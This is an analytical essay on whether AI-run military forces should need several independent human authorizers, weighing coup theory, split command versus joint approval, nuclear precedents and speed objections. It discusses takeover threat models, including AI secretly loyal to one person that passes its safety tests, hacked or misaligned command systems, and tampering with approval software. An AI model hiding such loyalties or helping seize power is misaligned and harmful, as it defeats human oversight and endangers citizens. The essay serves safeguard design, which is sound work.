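# Should control of AI-run military forces require several independent human authorizers?

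## The proposal and the danger it is meant to prevent

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by one person or a small group, usually with the help of soldiers. In a self-coup, the head of government seizes power beyond the legal limits of the office. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), the political scientist Naunihal Singh said there were around ten coup attempts a year during the Cold War, and about half succeeded. The rate has fallen since, and mature democracies hardly ever face a coup from their own military.

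*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could make a coup possible even in an established democracy, and that a single person might manage it. Much of the danger it describes comes from AI-run military forces, meaning weapons and robots that carry out orders without human soldiers. Among other things, it recommends that governments ensure no single person can direct enough of these systems to stage a coup. The report was published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. It concerns systems much more capable than those of that date, able to replace soldiers completely and outperform top human experts at tasks such as weapons design and strategic planning.

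### Why coups need many people, and how a few can win

The proposal makes sense only given an account of how coups work, and Davidson and his co-authors rely on Singh's. In *Seizing power* (2014), Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He described coups as coordination games, a term from game theory that he defines in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* as "situations in which each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". He rejected the common views that a coup is a battle, which the stronger side wins, or a kind of election, which goes to the side with more support.

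When a coup begins, an officer who backs the losing side could face prison or death. A long struggle could also lead to civil war, with soldiers killing their own countrymen. Singh told Democracy Paradox that this prospect haunts officers. Some of them recalled joining the side that seemed to be winning even though they preferred the other. If most officers reason this way, their belief that the coup will succeed is enough to make it succeed.

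Plotters therefore try to change what people believe. They seize the radio station and announce that the generals are with them and the old government is finished. They occupy a few important buildings so that the announcement sounds true. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson described another of Singh's examples. The plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. Nobody objects, because each person suspects that the others really have agreed and takes their silence as confirmation.

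A minority of an army can carry out a successful coup. Davidson imagined a plotter who uses a tenth of the army to storm the key buildings and threaten the key commanders. The other soldiers may prefer the old government, but they do not know that about one another, and finding out is dangerous. Real cases have involved far smaller fractions. Davidson and colleagues cite 150 soldiers who overthrew the president of Gabon, 60 who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Plotters with superior force can also fail. The historian Danny Orbach recounts that the Soviet plotters of 1991 had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's side, but called off their attack on the parliament because they were almost certain that their troops would not obey.

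Singh's theory has critics. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, pointed to Turkey in 2016, where rebels captured a major television station but still lost after President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. He also argued that Singh gives too little weight to ideology. In Japan in 1936, some generals leaned towards the rebels until the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered them to put the revolt down. Beth Rabinowitz, a political scientist, raised a similar doubt in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. She cited a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, which seems better explained by loyalty than by messaging. These objections seem fair, but they don't undermine the part of the theory that matters here, which is that a coup depends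 on what a large number of armed people choose to do, whether from calculation or belief.

Singh's evidence suggests that the public is a weak substitute for those choices. In a post for Good Authority, he wrote that coups succeeded no less often against governments that probably had popular support. Turkey's case suggests that he overstated this. Still, if the outcome is mostly decided inside the armed forces, a safeguard has to work there too.

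Self-coups also depend on soldiers, which makes human soldiers a real but unreliable check on a leader. *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (Grewal, 2024) lists Guatemala in 1993, Indonesia in 2001, and Peru and Brazil in 2022 as places where presidents failed to extend their power because the military would not help. In Tunisia in 2021, however, the army obeyed President Kais Saied's order to shut down parliament. Grewal argues that armies that stay out of politics, as democracies want them to, are less likely to launch their own coups but more likely to go along with a president's, because they see refusing an order as political meddling.

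### What changes when machines replace the soldiers

A person who commands machines that simply obey does not have to persuade troops that everyone else has joined, or fear that they will refuse to fire or warn a journalist the night before. Other armed forces may still resist, so what people expect others to do still matters somewhat, but the commander starts with a force that nobody had to win over.

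That body need not be the whole army. The interviewer on AXRP suggested that a plotter would need nearly all the AI systems to share the same loyalty, but Davidson said it would be enough for 10% to be secretly loyal to the plotter if the other 90% fell back on inaction in any constitutional crisis. Designers who make weapons stand aside when the law is unclear, as a precaution, would therefore reproduce in software the passivity that let 60 soldiers take Dahomey.

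Davidson and colleagues give several reasons why a military might build machines that answer to one person. A head of state is often also the formal head of the armed forces, and so has a respectable argument for demanding obedience. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do when authorities disagree about the law, and people may not trust it to judge. During a war, or under threat of one, a rushed deployment may seem the lesser evil.

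Davidson's spoken version of the story requires no cunning. Tension with China rises, the United States hurries AI into its forces, and the president insists that military AI should follow the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. The takeover need not happen on a single dramatic day. The president ignores a court ruling, then sends robots to clear a protest that human soldiers would have refused to clear, and it gradually becomes obvious that nobody can stop him. Davidson was not confident that current law would forbid such an army, although he thought it plainly violated the spirit of the US Constitution. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly one in ten but called the figure "very made up", so it is better read as a sign of how seriously he takes the danger than as a forecast.

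AI could also make a coup harder to undo. Davidson mentioned a Ghanaian military government that eventually handed power back because so much of society was unhappy with its rule, and the country could not function without their cooperation. A ruler with sufficiently capable AI might use it to replace the people who refused to cooperate, and later the allies who had helped with the coup.

### The rule and its two designs

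Davidson and his co-authors include distributed control over military AI systems among their candidate rules for the legitimate use of AI. Militaries should design their command structures so that "no single individual can control enough military AI systems to stage a coup". They could route every order through several officials in the normal hierarchy, or require several senior officials to approve orders, possibly with a judicial veto. An appendix on military capabilities describes both arrangements more fully.

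The first, which may be called split command, keeps the existing chain of command, in which orders pass from the head of the armed forces down to those who carry them out. Each lower-ranking officer takes charge of a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general who wants to use many weapons must go through those officers, any of whom might refuse.

The second, joint approval, lets a large force act as one coordinated group, but its orders take effect only after several people, the authorizers, have approved them. Davidson and colleagues do not say how many authorizers there should be. A simple version would require approval from any three of five, similar to some safeguards on nuclear weapons. The force could then still act if two authorizers were missing, and a plotter who held one of the five posts would need two accomplices.

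Split command and joint approval fail in different ways. Suppose a hundred officers each control a hundredth of an AI-run force. A general who needs a tenth of it must win over ten of them, and the coup may succeed if the other ninety do nothing. Split command therefore preserves Singh's game, with officers as the players instead of soldiers. Under joint approval, a plotter controls none of the force until enough authorizers agree, and then controls all of it. Announcing a coup to a room and waiting for objections doesn't work if the weapons stay put until three people have actively approved, though frightening those three into approving might still help a plotter.

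The appendix adds two refinements to joint approval. First, larger changes in strategic objectives could require more approvers. Turning a force from the border towards the capital, for example, might take more signatures than moving a patrol, though this is only an illustration and the appendix gives no scale. Second, a court could have the chance to veto unlawful orders. Unlike an order that needs approval, an order subject to veto goes ahead if the judges do nothing. The appendix does not specify how long they would have to decide.

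The paper describes its recommendations as preliminary and acknowledges significant uncertainty about which rules would work best. It proposes the rule alongside others, including training military AI to refuse illegal orders and, more speculatively, banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens.

### How many machines are enough?

The rule depends on the word "enough", but Davidson and his co-authors never put a number on it, and it is hard to see how they could have. If a few battalions, or even ten soldiers, can take a country, we can't infer a safe minimum from history. The force a plotter needs depends on what everybody else does, and others may hold back because they fear bloodshed, because someone has intimidated their commanders, or because they cannot tell what is happening until it is over. A hundred robots might therefore be enough on one night but not on another.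 Location also matters, since a hundred robots beside the parliament are worth more to a plotter than thousands on a distant frontier.

Counting the machines that a person can send into action would miss the danger from those he can keep idle. Davidson and colleagues observe in a footnote that a flawed command structure might let a head of state stop military AI from opposing a coup even if it did not let him use it to carry one out. In Davidson's 10% example, a plotter needs the power to keep the other 90% idle as well as control of the 10%. A limit on one person's control would therefore have to cover orders to stand down as well as orders to attack.

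The authors argue that what counts as a military system should depend more on capability than on intended function, so general-purpose robots that someone could quickly convert into a fighting force should face similar safeguards. A fixed cap, at a tenth of the force or any other share, would account for little of this. Davidson gave the 10% figure in conversation as an example, not an estimate. It might be better to ask, case by case, whether a given person could hold the capital with the systems under his command if no one else acted. The authors want many independent groups to test military AI in a very wide range of scenarios before deployment, and those tests could include this question.

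### What the rule covers

Requiring several independent authorizers addresses a different problem from the common proposal to keep a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what a weapon does. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues for human engagement as a guard against error, because an AI system that relies on data it has itself validated can reinforce its own assumptions and drift away from the facts. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* similarly treats the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as a basis for accrediting systems that make fewer mistakes.

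Requiring a human in the loop would not stop a president from ordering robots to surround the legislature, because the president is that human. The robots could identify every target correctly and do exactly as he asks. A US memorandum of June 2026 required the Pentagon to write into its directive that such machines must respect the chain of command, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). That requirement guards against machines that act on their own, but it leaves intact the power of the person at the top of the chain, which the Forethought rule would divide.

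The rule offers limited protection even against coups. Davidson and colleagues describe four routes to a coup with military AI, and their table lists distributed control as a remedy for only one of them, a flawed command structure in which the machines openly take orders from a single leader.

The rule does little to protect against AI with secret loyalties. Someone, most plausibly an executive at a leading AI company, could arrange for the AI to pass its safety tests and later serve him. Weapons controlled by that AI would then ignore the authorizers. The paper recommends buying from several suppliers that use AI from different developers, and fitting a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgment. Davidson suggested on AXRP that one company's system might steer a robot while another company's could shut it down.

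Hacking also bypasses the approvals, since an attacker with far better tools than anyone else could disable some weapons and take over others. Dividing command among many officers might slow this down if each group ran on separate software. It would help much less if one set of AI designers had left the same flaw in most of the weapons, which, according to the paper, could happen if the work were rushed.

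The last route is a force built in secret, designed by AI and manufactured by robots. A company might build it, or a head of state might abuse procurement to assemble a personal guard. Such a force would break the rule on distributed control, but the rule could not be enforced unless somebody knew the force existed. The authors therefore look to government oversight of weapons research and of factories that could switch to making weapons. A plotter whom the authorizers would refuse may try any of these other routes, so the value of the rule depends partly on how well the defences against them work.

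The rule faces three objections on the route that it does address: collecting approvals takes too long in a fast-moving fight, a force may be unable to act on a legitimate order when its authorizers are dead or out of reach, and shared control conflicts with a chain of command that ends in one person.

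## The case for requiring several people

Human soldiers bring judgment to an army as well as labour, and the case for several authorizers starts from what happens to that judgment when machines take over the work. Stefan Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for Forethought, treats this as a network design problem. An army is a hierarchy in which each level breaks its orders into smaller ones for the level below. An order to take an island becomes, several levels down, an instruction to steer one ship to certain coordinates. This works only if people at each level accept the authority of the level above. If everyone did what they wanted, the army would split into parts working against each other.

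Their obedience has limits, though. A unit may question an order that doesn't fit what it sees, an officer may delay carrying out a reckless command, and either may refuse a manifestly unlawful order. Torges regards this limited independence as a safety valve, because subordinates do not automatically carry out a corrupt order from a high level. The presidents of Peru and Brazil met similar resistance in 2022, when they could not get their militaries to help them.

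### How control collects at the top

Automation removes the people who could refuse an order, starting at the bottom of the chain of command. In the "loyal wingman" model, which the US Air Force is pursuing with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of drones, replacing pilots who could have hesitated or refused. At the next stage, a human gives a lead machine, such as a drone mothership, only a broad objective like suppressing the air defences in a sector, and the machine works out each drone's part. Torges sees nothing in principle to stop this process from continuing up the chain until one person commands a network of machines that reliably carries out that person's orders.

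The risk rises long before that point. Torges argues that it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force, where control means that nobody else can refuse their orders. A military could concentrate control this way without dismissing any soldiers, by building a large autonomous branch beside the human one.

Torges argues that redundancy in a command network protects a force against an enemy who destroys parts of it, but not against someone who gains control of the system that commands it. This responds to a possible objection from military engineers that modern command networks have no single point of failure. The Pentagon's main programme for linking its forces, CJADC2, aims for so many redundant paths that losing any one link cannot break the network. If anything, that redundancy would help a plotter, because his orders would still get through if somebody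 cut a link.

Outsiders who hack the command system, insiders who misuse their place in it, and misaligned AI systems, which pursue unintended objectives, could all exploit this concentration. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that a hacked model may behave much like a misaligned one, and that many of the same tools can detect both. But misalignment can emerge from training without any adversary, and it may get worse as systems become more capable. The demand for several authorizers mainly concerns insiders, especially the person at the top.

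This concentration of control can happen even if nobody wants it, because militaries have other reasons to automate. Machines don't tire or panic, they shorten the time between spotting a target and firing at it, and they can process more information than any human staff. They may also cost less than soldiers, and a military can add machines faster than it can recruit and train people. Politicians like to put fewer of their own citizens at risk. Once one country has automated, its rivals may feel forced to follow. Some leaders may also prefer subordinates that do not question them.

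Torges expects officers protecting their careers to slow the integration of AI into militaries, but he doubts they will stop it. When drones first threatened the standing of Air Force pilots, the service delayed until wartime demand forced a rapid expansion, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates compared to pulling teeth. This is only one precedent, but the pressures Torges lists are common in military procurement, so his argument does not require anyone to have bad intentions until the AI systems are in place. He thinks militaries are still years from the integration that would make a catastrophe possible, but he argues for acting now because safeguards may come too late if militaries have to add them to a finished system.

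### Three classes of safeguard

Torges calls his first class of safeguard "integrity of command", which means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Each machine could require orders to carry a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The military would then have to protect the keys, the software that turns broad orders into detailed ones, and any people who handle either. These measures protect a commander from impostors, but they offer no protection from the commander himself, and they make his control more secure by shutting everyone else out.

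Containment limits the damage when someone compromises one part of the network below the top. Separate systems could command air and ground forces, or forces in different regions. Orders could carry mission limits on place, time and type of target, which every lower-level order must respect. Torges also suggests a mix of AI suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues did, and separate updates for each system.

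Torges's third class, soundness of command, checks the decisions of the highest authority. Since nobody ranks above that authority, the check has to come from equals or subordinates. Torges describes two forms. In joint approval, which he calls "command concurrence," each authorizer decides on the merits whether to sign the order. In downstream refusal, the humans or machines that receive an order reject it if it fails a narrow test, for example because it is manifestly unlawful or contradicts what their own sensors show.

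Split command is harder to classify than joint approval because it combines containment with downstream refusal. The containment comes from each officer being able to reach only a small group of weapons. That alone would not stop a coup from the top. Torges points out that one person could still command all the compartments, using a different key for each. Split command checks a leader because a human officer holds each compartment and can refuse, so it loses most of its value if the officers merely forward orders.

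Requiring several human authorizers may be useful even if machines can reliably refuse unlawful orders. Torges thinks militaries are more likely to accept refusal by machines, once it is accurate and hard to fool, because its criteria are narrow and predictable. But narrow criteria are also a weakness. An order to secure the parliament against a terrorist threat may pass a machine's legal check if the machine has only the commander's account of the threat. A human authorizer can withhold approval because the account seems wrong or the plan is unwise. A plotter could also try to alter the software that refuses orders.

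A commander could also try to disable the joint approval requirement by altering the software that counts the signatures. Without protection against such tampering, the requirement would do little to restrain him. Torges therefore recommends separating command of the force from access to the AI models and their updates, and putting each safeguard under the control of someone other than the person it restrains. He prefers hardware to software and statute to policy, because hardware and statutes are harder to change quietly, and he wants tripwires that would reveal any tampering.

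Torges expects leaders to resist command concurrence most, because it lets another person block them for any reason. They have less reason to resist containment, and good reason to accept integrity of command, which leaves all their options open. He places his hope in other powerful people, such as legislators, because a force loyal to one person would threaten them. He considers concurrence most plausible for domestic deployments, where US law already has something like it. In domestic emergencies involving weapons of mass destruction, he writes, the military can act only if the Secretary of Defense and the Attorney General jointly decide it should. A coup would also take place at home, so a rule limited to domestic deployments would leave out much less than it seems to.

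### What nuclear forces do below the leader

Torges took his three classes from nuclear command, where a few people have long controlled overwhelming force. Most nuclear safeguards protect the leader's authority from people lower down. The two-person rule, which stops anyone from performing a critical task alone, guards against an operator who has gone rogue or is under someone else's influence. Coded locks, called permissive action links in the United States, keep thieves and unauthorized crews from using a weapon. The Gold Codes confirm that an order comes from someone entitled to give it. Different weapons have different codes, and no single launch centre controls the whole arsenal, so one breach cannot spread to the rest.

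Other safeguards protect against error. American officials convene a launch conference only when two independent kinds of sensor confirm an attack. Bombers that took off on warning turned back unless they received an authenticated order to strike. In some arrangements, one institution also holds the weapons while another has the authority to order their use.

States divide the decision itself much less often. Torges believes that almost no nuclear power requires a second person to agree to the leader's order. He notes that Israel is reportedly an exception, and that weapons NATO allies would deliver under nuclear-sharing agreements are a partial one. In China, launch authority rests solely with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*.

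The famous example of concurrence comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the Soviet submarine B-59 was under depth-charge attack and out of contact with Moscow. Launching its nuclear torpedo required all three senior officers present to agree, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Torges credits him with preventing a nuclear war. One independent refusal can matter a great deal, even among officers on the same submarine and facing the same danger. But Arkhipov was restraining fellow officers who were cut off from their government, while a rule against coups would have to restrain the government's own leader.

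The nuclear record is therefore a strong precedent for requiring two people to carry out an order, but a weak one for requiring several people to give it. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* recommends that nuclear states conduct reviews with the same emphasis. These reviews look for ways that weapons might go off through accident, misunderstanding or unauthorized action, so they don't cover a deliberate order from the rightful leader. This gap may weaken the case for joint approval less than it seems to. The designers of nuclear command had little reason to plan for a head of state taking over his own capital, because that is hard to do with a nuclear missile, but robots could occupy the city street by street.

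The technical comparison with nuclear launch orders is also inaccurate in places. A nuclear launch order passes down the chain unchanged, so even the crew at the bottom can check that it came from the top. But an order to take an island has to be turned into instructions for ships and drones. The AI that does this cannot sign the instructions with the leader's key, and the leader cannot approve thousands of them, so the AI signs with its own key. Anyone who takes control of that AI then commands everything below it, even if the signature system works perfectly. Three authorizers could approve the order to take the island, and the compromised AI could still send the ships somewhere else.

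Nuclear weapons also don't run on a common layer of software that an attacker could corrupt all at once, as a fleet of drones might. And a nuclear launch is easy to recognise as a decision that needs special approval. A conventional force does many things every day, and Torges leaves open how the force's software would identify which orders need several signatures. NTI warns more broadly that AI may undermine three assumptions behind reviews of nuclear safety: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment stays central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. Safeguards that an AI-run force borrowed from nuclear practice would depend on the same assumptions.

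### Three of five, with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how much joint approval could add. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that each person who might hold authority over the force has a 5% chance of backing a coup, and that nobody's choice affects anyone else's. With a single commander, the chance that the force joins a coup is 5%. If orders need any three of five authorizers, the plot needs at least three backers, and the chance of that is

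10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12%.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five would back it.

Suppose also that each person is reachable 90% of the time and approves any legitimate order. A single commander would approve 90% of these orders, while at least three of the five would be available to approve them about 99% of the time. In this example, joint approval makes the force safer, and also more dependable because two people can be unreachable without blocking a legitimate order.

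Requiring more approvals from the same group also makes it easier for a plotter to keep the force idle. If an order needs three of five approvals, three people must refuse to block it, but if it needs four, two could block it.

| Approvals needed | Enough people back a coup to use the force | Enough people back it to keep the force idle | A legitimate order gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One commander | 5% | 5% | 90% |
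| Any two of five | 2.3% | 0.003% | over 99.9% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% | 99% |
| Any four of five | 0.003% | 2.3% | 92% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 23% | 59% |

Requiring more authorizers makes the force harder to misuse but easier to paralyse. A simple majority protects equally against both. That seems a better reason to require three of five than the rule's resemblance to nuclear practice.

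These figures depend heavily on people choosing independently. If there is also a 2% chance that a plotter captures all five together, by appointing them, threatening them or giving them the same false intelligence, the chance of misuse under the three-of-five rule rises to about 2.1%, roughly eighteen times what it was. Requiring a fourth signature would lower it only to 2.0%, so making the authorizers harder to capture would then help far more than requiring more signatures. The 99% figure also depends on independence, since one attack on a shared communications network could cut off everyone at once.

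The risk also depends on where the plot begins. A plotter who already holds one of the five posts has about a 1.4% chance of finding the two accomplices he needs. This is still far safer than sole command, under which a commander who wants a coup needs no one's approval.

Split command looks less reassuring under the same assumptions. Suppose, as before, that a hundred officers each command a hundredth of the force. If a coup needs ten of them, the chance that at least ten would back it is about 2.8%. If it needs only five, the chance is 56%. Split command therefore depends much more on knowing how small a force could take the capital, which is very hard. The calculation somewhat overstates the risk, because a general would have to find his supporters without approaching anyone who would report him. But officers who expect a coup to succeed may join it for that reason alone, as Singh's account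 of coups suggests, in which case their choices are far from independent.

### What happens when rulers divide their forces

There is better historical evidence on split command than on joint approval, because many rulers have divided their armed forces to protect themselves from coups. In one common method, which political scientists call counterbalancing, the ruler sets up presidential guards, militarized police or other forces outside the military's chain of command, so that the army no longer has a monopoly on force.

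De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested whether counterbalancing works, using new data on state security forces across countries and over time, along with sixteen case studies of coup attempts. She extended the work in a 2020 book, whose dataset covers 110 countries over fifty years and draws on more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). She included rulers who fell as well as those who survived. Many earlier studies had looked only at survivors, which made it hard to tell whether counterbalancing had saved them.

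*How to Prevent Coups d'État* supports dividing control of armed force. Its main finding is that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with other security forces. Of its sixteen cases, twelve attempts failed and four succeeded. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* explains that separate forces had a motive to resist, because a new regime might demote or disband them. This mostly accounted for the effect, rather than any difficulty plotters had in coordinating several forces.

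However, counterbalancing did not reduce the number of coup attempts. Creating a new force was associated with a higher risk of an attempt in the following year, perhaps because the army resented its new rival. De Bruin acknowledged that her data could not rule out that rulers create new forces when they already have reason to fear a coup. The type of force seemed to matter, since new popular militias and intelligence services were associated with a higher risk, while new presidential guards and militarized police showed no statistically significant link.

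Armed rivals also made coup attempts more likely to turn into civil wars, although few did. De Bruin compared two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that grew into a civil war. This is a serious drawback of split command, because officers who can use their own machines to resist a coup can also use them to fight each other.

The evidence that dividing military forces discourages coup attempts is weaker than the evidence that it helps defeat them, because researchers disagree about whether it deters attempts. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* found that counterbalancing deterred coup activity, using a global sample from 1961 to 2000 and a statistical model that accounts for the fact that only attempted coups can succeed or fail. But a reviewer of De Bruin's book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) had been unimpressed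 by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups after doing earlier research. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) treats military retaliation as a significant risk for dictators who divide their forces, and builds on research suggesting that timing is essential.

De Bruin's research applies only partly to AI-run forces. She studied traditional military coups, not self-coups, and mostly in countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has. A presidential guard that protects a ruler from the army may be the force he needs to overturn the constitution. The officers in split command would also belong to the same military and answer to the same superiors, whereas the counterweights she studied were separate organisations with their own interests. If resistance depends on those interests, a hundred officers from one service may be a weaker barrier than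 a few groups of machines under separate institutions. That arrangement would be closer to the one De Bruin studied, and would bring more of its risk of civil war.

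## The objections from speed and readiness

Rulers who divided their armies did so mainly because they feared enemies at home. A military also has to fight enemies abroad, and it buys AI largely to make decisions faster than they do. If its commanders must wait for several people to authorize an action, they lose some of that advantage over an enemy without the same requirement.

### How little time commanders have

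Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used AI to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. That is one every 86 seconds, more than double the tempo at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting program, which gives the program's pace as up to 5,000 targets in a day, or one every 17 seconds. Five people who had to confer about each target could not have kept up at these rates.

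Individual decisions are getting faster too. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that AI had cut decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool with that goal. In a vignette on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, a commander has ninety seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's AI has recommended, and a legal officer has thirty seconds to advise. These times are imagined, not measured, though the vignette's author claims to have been present for such decisions.

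Air defence leaves even less time. During the Iraq war, the operator of an American Patriot battery that hit an allied Tornado jet had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, according to ARI, an American AI policy group.

Jamming adds to the problem, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive human approval. ARI considers this the strongest military case for autonomy, since the drone must either continue its mission alone or stop operating. An enemy who knew a force needed several approvals would also have good reason to attack the links between the authorizers, which might be easier than shooting down thousands of drones.

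Hurried approvals may not add much protection anyway. Mysyshyn told the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", since the person pressing it may lack the time or information to challenge the machine. After the Tornado shootdown, the US Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that a human had to take a deliberate step before they could fire. A tactical director then ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and this automatically triggered a second attack on a friendly aircraft. ARI argues that operators under time pressure tend to approve whatever the machine proposes. Five people looking at the same screen for ninety seconds would probably do the same, so requiring several approvals for each strike would slow the response a lot without adding much protection.

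### Reserving approval for large decisions

The speed objection defeats a rule that requires approval for every shot, but under the Forethought proposal the authorizers could instead approve a mission and its limits of place, time, target and purpose. The force could then act within those limits at machine speed. This also helps when jamming cuts the link, because the drones carry their limits with them.

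A force of 2,000 drones guarding an island against invasion would have only seconds to respond to an approaching missile. Nobody can usefully approve an interception in that time, so the authorizers would give the drones permission in advance to shoot down missiles near the island. This would add little to the risk of a coup, provided that the permission really covers only missiles, because shooting down missiles near an island doesn't help anyone seize a government.

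Striking a landing craft within the mission limits takes seconds to minutes. One officer or the drones themselves might make the decision, which would not need the authorizers. One officer can approve a strike quickly. The U.S. Army's *In the Pacific, 25th ID Soldiers lead Army's push* describes an exercise in which leaders at a command post verified and approved an attack on a simulated target "with a few clicks" before the order went to a howitzer crew.

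US policy does not require even one human to approve each use of force. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, notes that the Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". ARI wants Congress to require that a person have at least five seconds to intervene before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. It cites research, including a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, suggesting that people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and gain little from having more than seven. Commanders could waive the rule for a necessary mission if they notified Congress, and time-critical defences such as missile interception would be exempt.

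The Cove suggests requiring a second authority to approve AI-recommended strikes above some threshold, such as a given probability of civilian harm, and letting each unit set the maximum delay. Like other rules that put a human in the loop, both proposals guard mainly against mistaken strikes. The second authority might not stop a deliberate plot, because that person could be the plotter's subordinate.

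Sending the drones to attack the mainland, or bringing them home to patrol the capital, is a much larger decision than an interception, and a government normally has hours or days to make it. Patrolling the capital is also the move a coup plotter needs. Taking half an hour to find three authorizers would ruin an interception but would hardly matter for these decisions.

AI may shorten this stage as well. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes an experimental tool meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. Faster planning gives the authorizers more time to consider the plan, since the enemy usually sets the deadline. But if both sides plan in seconds, a new objective may become urgent much sooner. The case for joint approval is therefore strongest for deployments at home,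 where a foreign enemy sets the deadline less often.

### Surprise attacks and widening limits

A surprise attack on the capital would require a large, urgent decision. The authorizers could approve a defence plan in advance, but the plan would let the force into the capital, and a leader might invent an attack to trigger it. Limiting the plan to certain targets would help. The speculative ban on firing at citizens that Davidson and colleagues discuss would still let autonomous weapons fight foreign invaders and AI systems inside the country, but would leave any human insurrection to the human army. A plotter would then have to convince the machines that legislators were foreign soldiers, which seems harder than convincing them that the country was under threat.

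Authorizers who fear blame for a delay may also set the limits too broadly. Permission to defend the whole country against any threat until further notice would give one commander nearly all the power that joint approval should withhold. A reasonable test is whether the commander could seize the capital without exceeding the limits.

The political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) described a "paradox of control" in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, a statement to the US Senate. The more tightly senior leaders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to find workarounds, which the leaders may not know about or fully understand. For example, officers who needed three signatures every morning might collect a week's worth in advance.

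The limits might also widen in small steps. The authorizers could extend the drones' area from the island to the nearest port, then to the roads behind it, then to the city beyond, and find each request reasonable because it differed little from the last. ARI describes a similar drift in air defence, where decades of automated systems made it normal for operators to approve the machine's decisions. Permissions that expire would help only if the authorizers compared each renewal with the original mission as well as with the previous permission.

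### The always/never dilemma

Even with plenty of time, a force is useless if nobody can give it a valid order. This problem is half of the always/never dilemma in nuclear strategy: weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. Feaver told the Senate that measures to meet one requirement can weaken the other. Letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons makes it harder for an enemy to disarm a country with a first strike, but it also makes unauthorized use more likely. Tighter controls can reduce the risk of unauthorized use but make a disarming strike easier, and in the worst case they cause the system to "fail impotent", unable to respond at all. An enemy who expects this has a strong incentive to strike first.

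Feaver thought proposals to make additional cabinet officials certify a launch order deserved study, but he urged great caution before Congress wrote any particular fix into law, because so much depends on operational details that outsiders cannot see. He preferred reforms that give the president and advisers more time to think, as long as the weapons remain usable.

Joint approval strengthens the "never" side, but it weakens the "always" side if an enemy can cut off several authorizers at once.

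Even so, the dilemma seems milder for an AI-run force than for a nuclear one. A nuclear force acts only on a single order, so losing everyone who can give that order disables it. The drones around the island already have a mission, so they could keep defending the island while the country replaced its authorizers. They could not take on a new objective in the meantime, which would matter if the war moved elsewhere.

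The country would still need a plan for authorizers who were dead, out of reach or unable to agree. Each could have a deputy, but a plotter could then cut off an unwilling authorizer and approach the deputy instead. With the invented numbers used earlier, two chances at each post would raise the probability of three corrupt approvals from 0.12% to about 0.8%. Deputies further down the chain of command bring another risk. Giles David Arceneaux, who studies nuclear command, argues that states endanger stability when they delegate the ability to use nuclear weapons to lower-level commanders early in a crisis.

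A three-of-five rule can work without deputies when two authorizers are absent. However, it lets a plotter choose which three to ask, so the two most likely to object might learn of the order only after the weapons had moved. Sending every request to all five would fix this. The rule should also always require three approvals. If it required only a majority of the authorizers who could be reached, a plotter who cut off four would need approval only from the fifth.

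Deadlock is usually less serious, because the existing mission continues. It could still be disastrous during an invasion if two authorizers wanted to defend one city, two wanted to defend another, and the fifth could not decide. The law could give one person emergency power over the force in such cases for, say, 24 hours. But a coup may take only one night, so this power would be much safer if it excluded the capital and its holder could not renew it alone.

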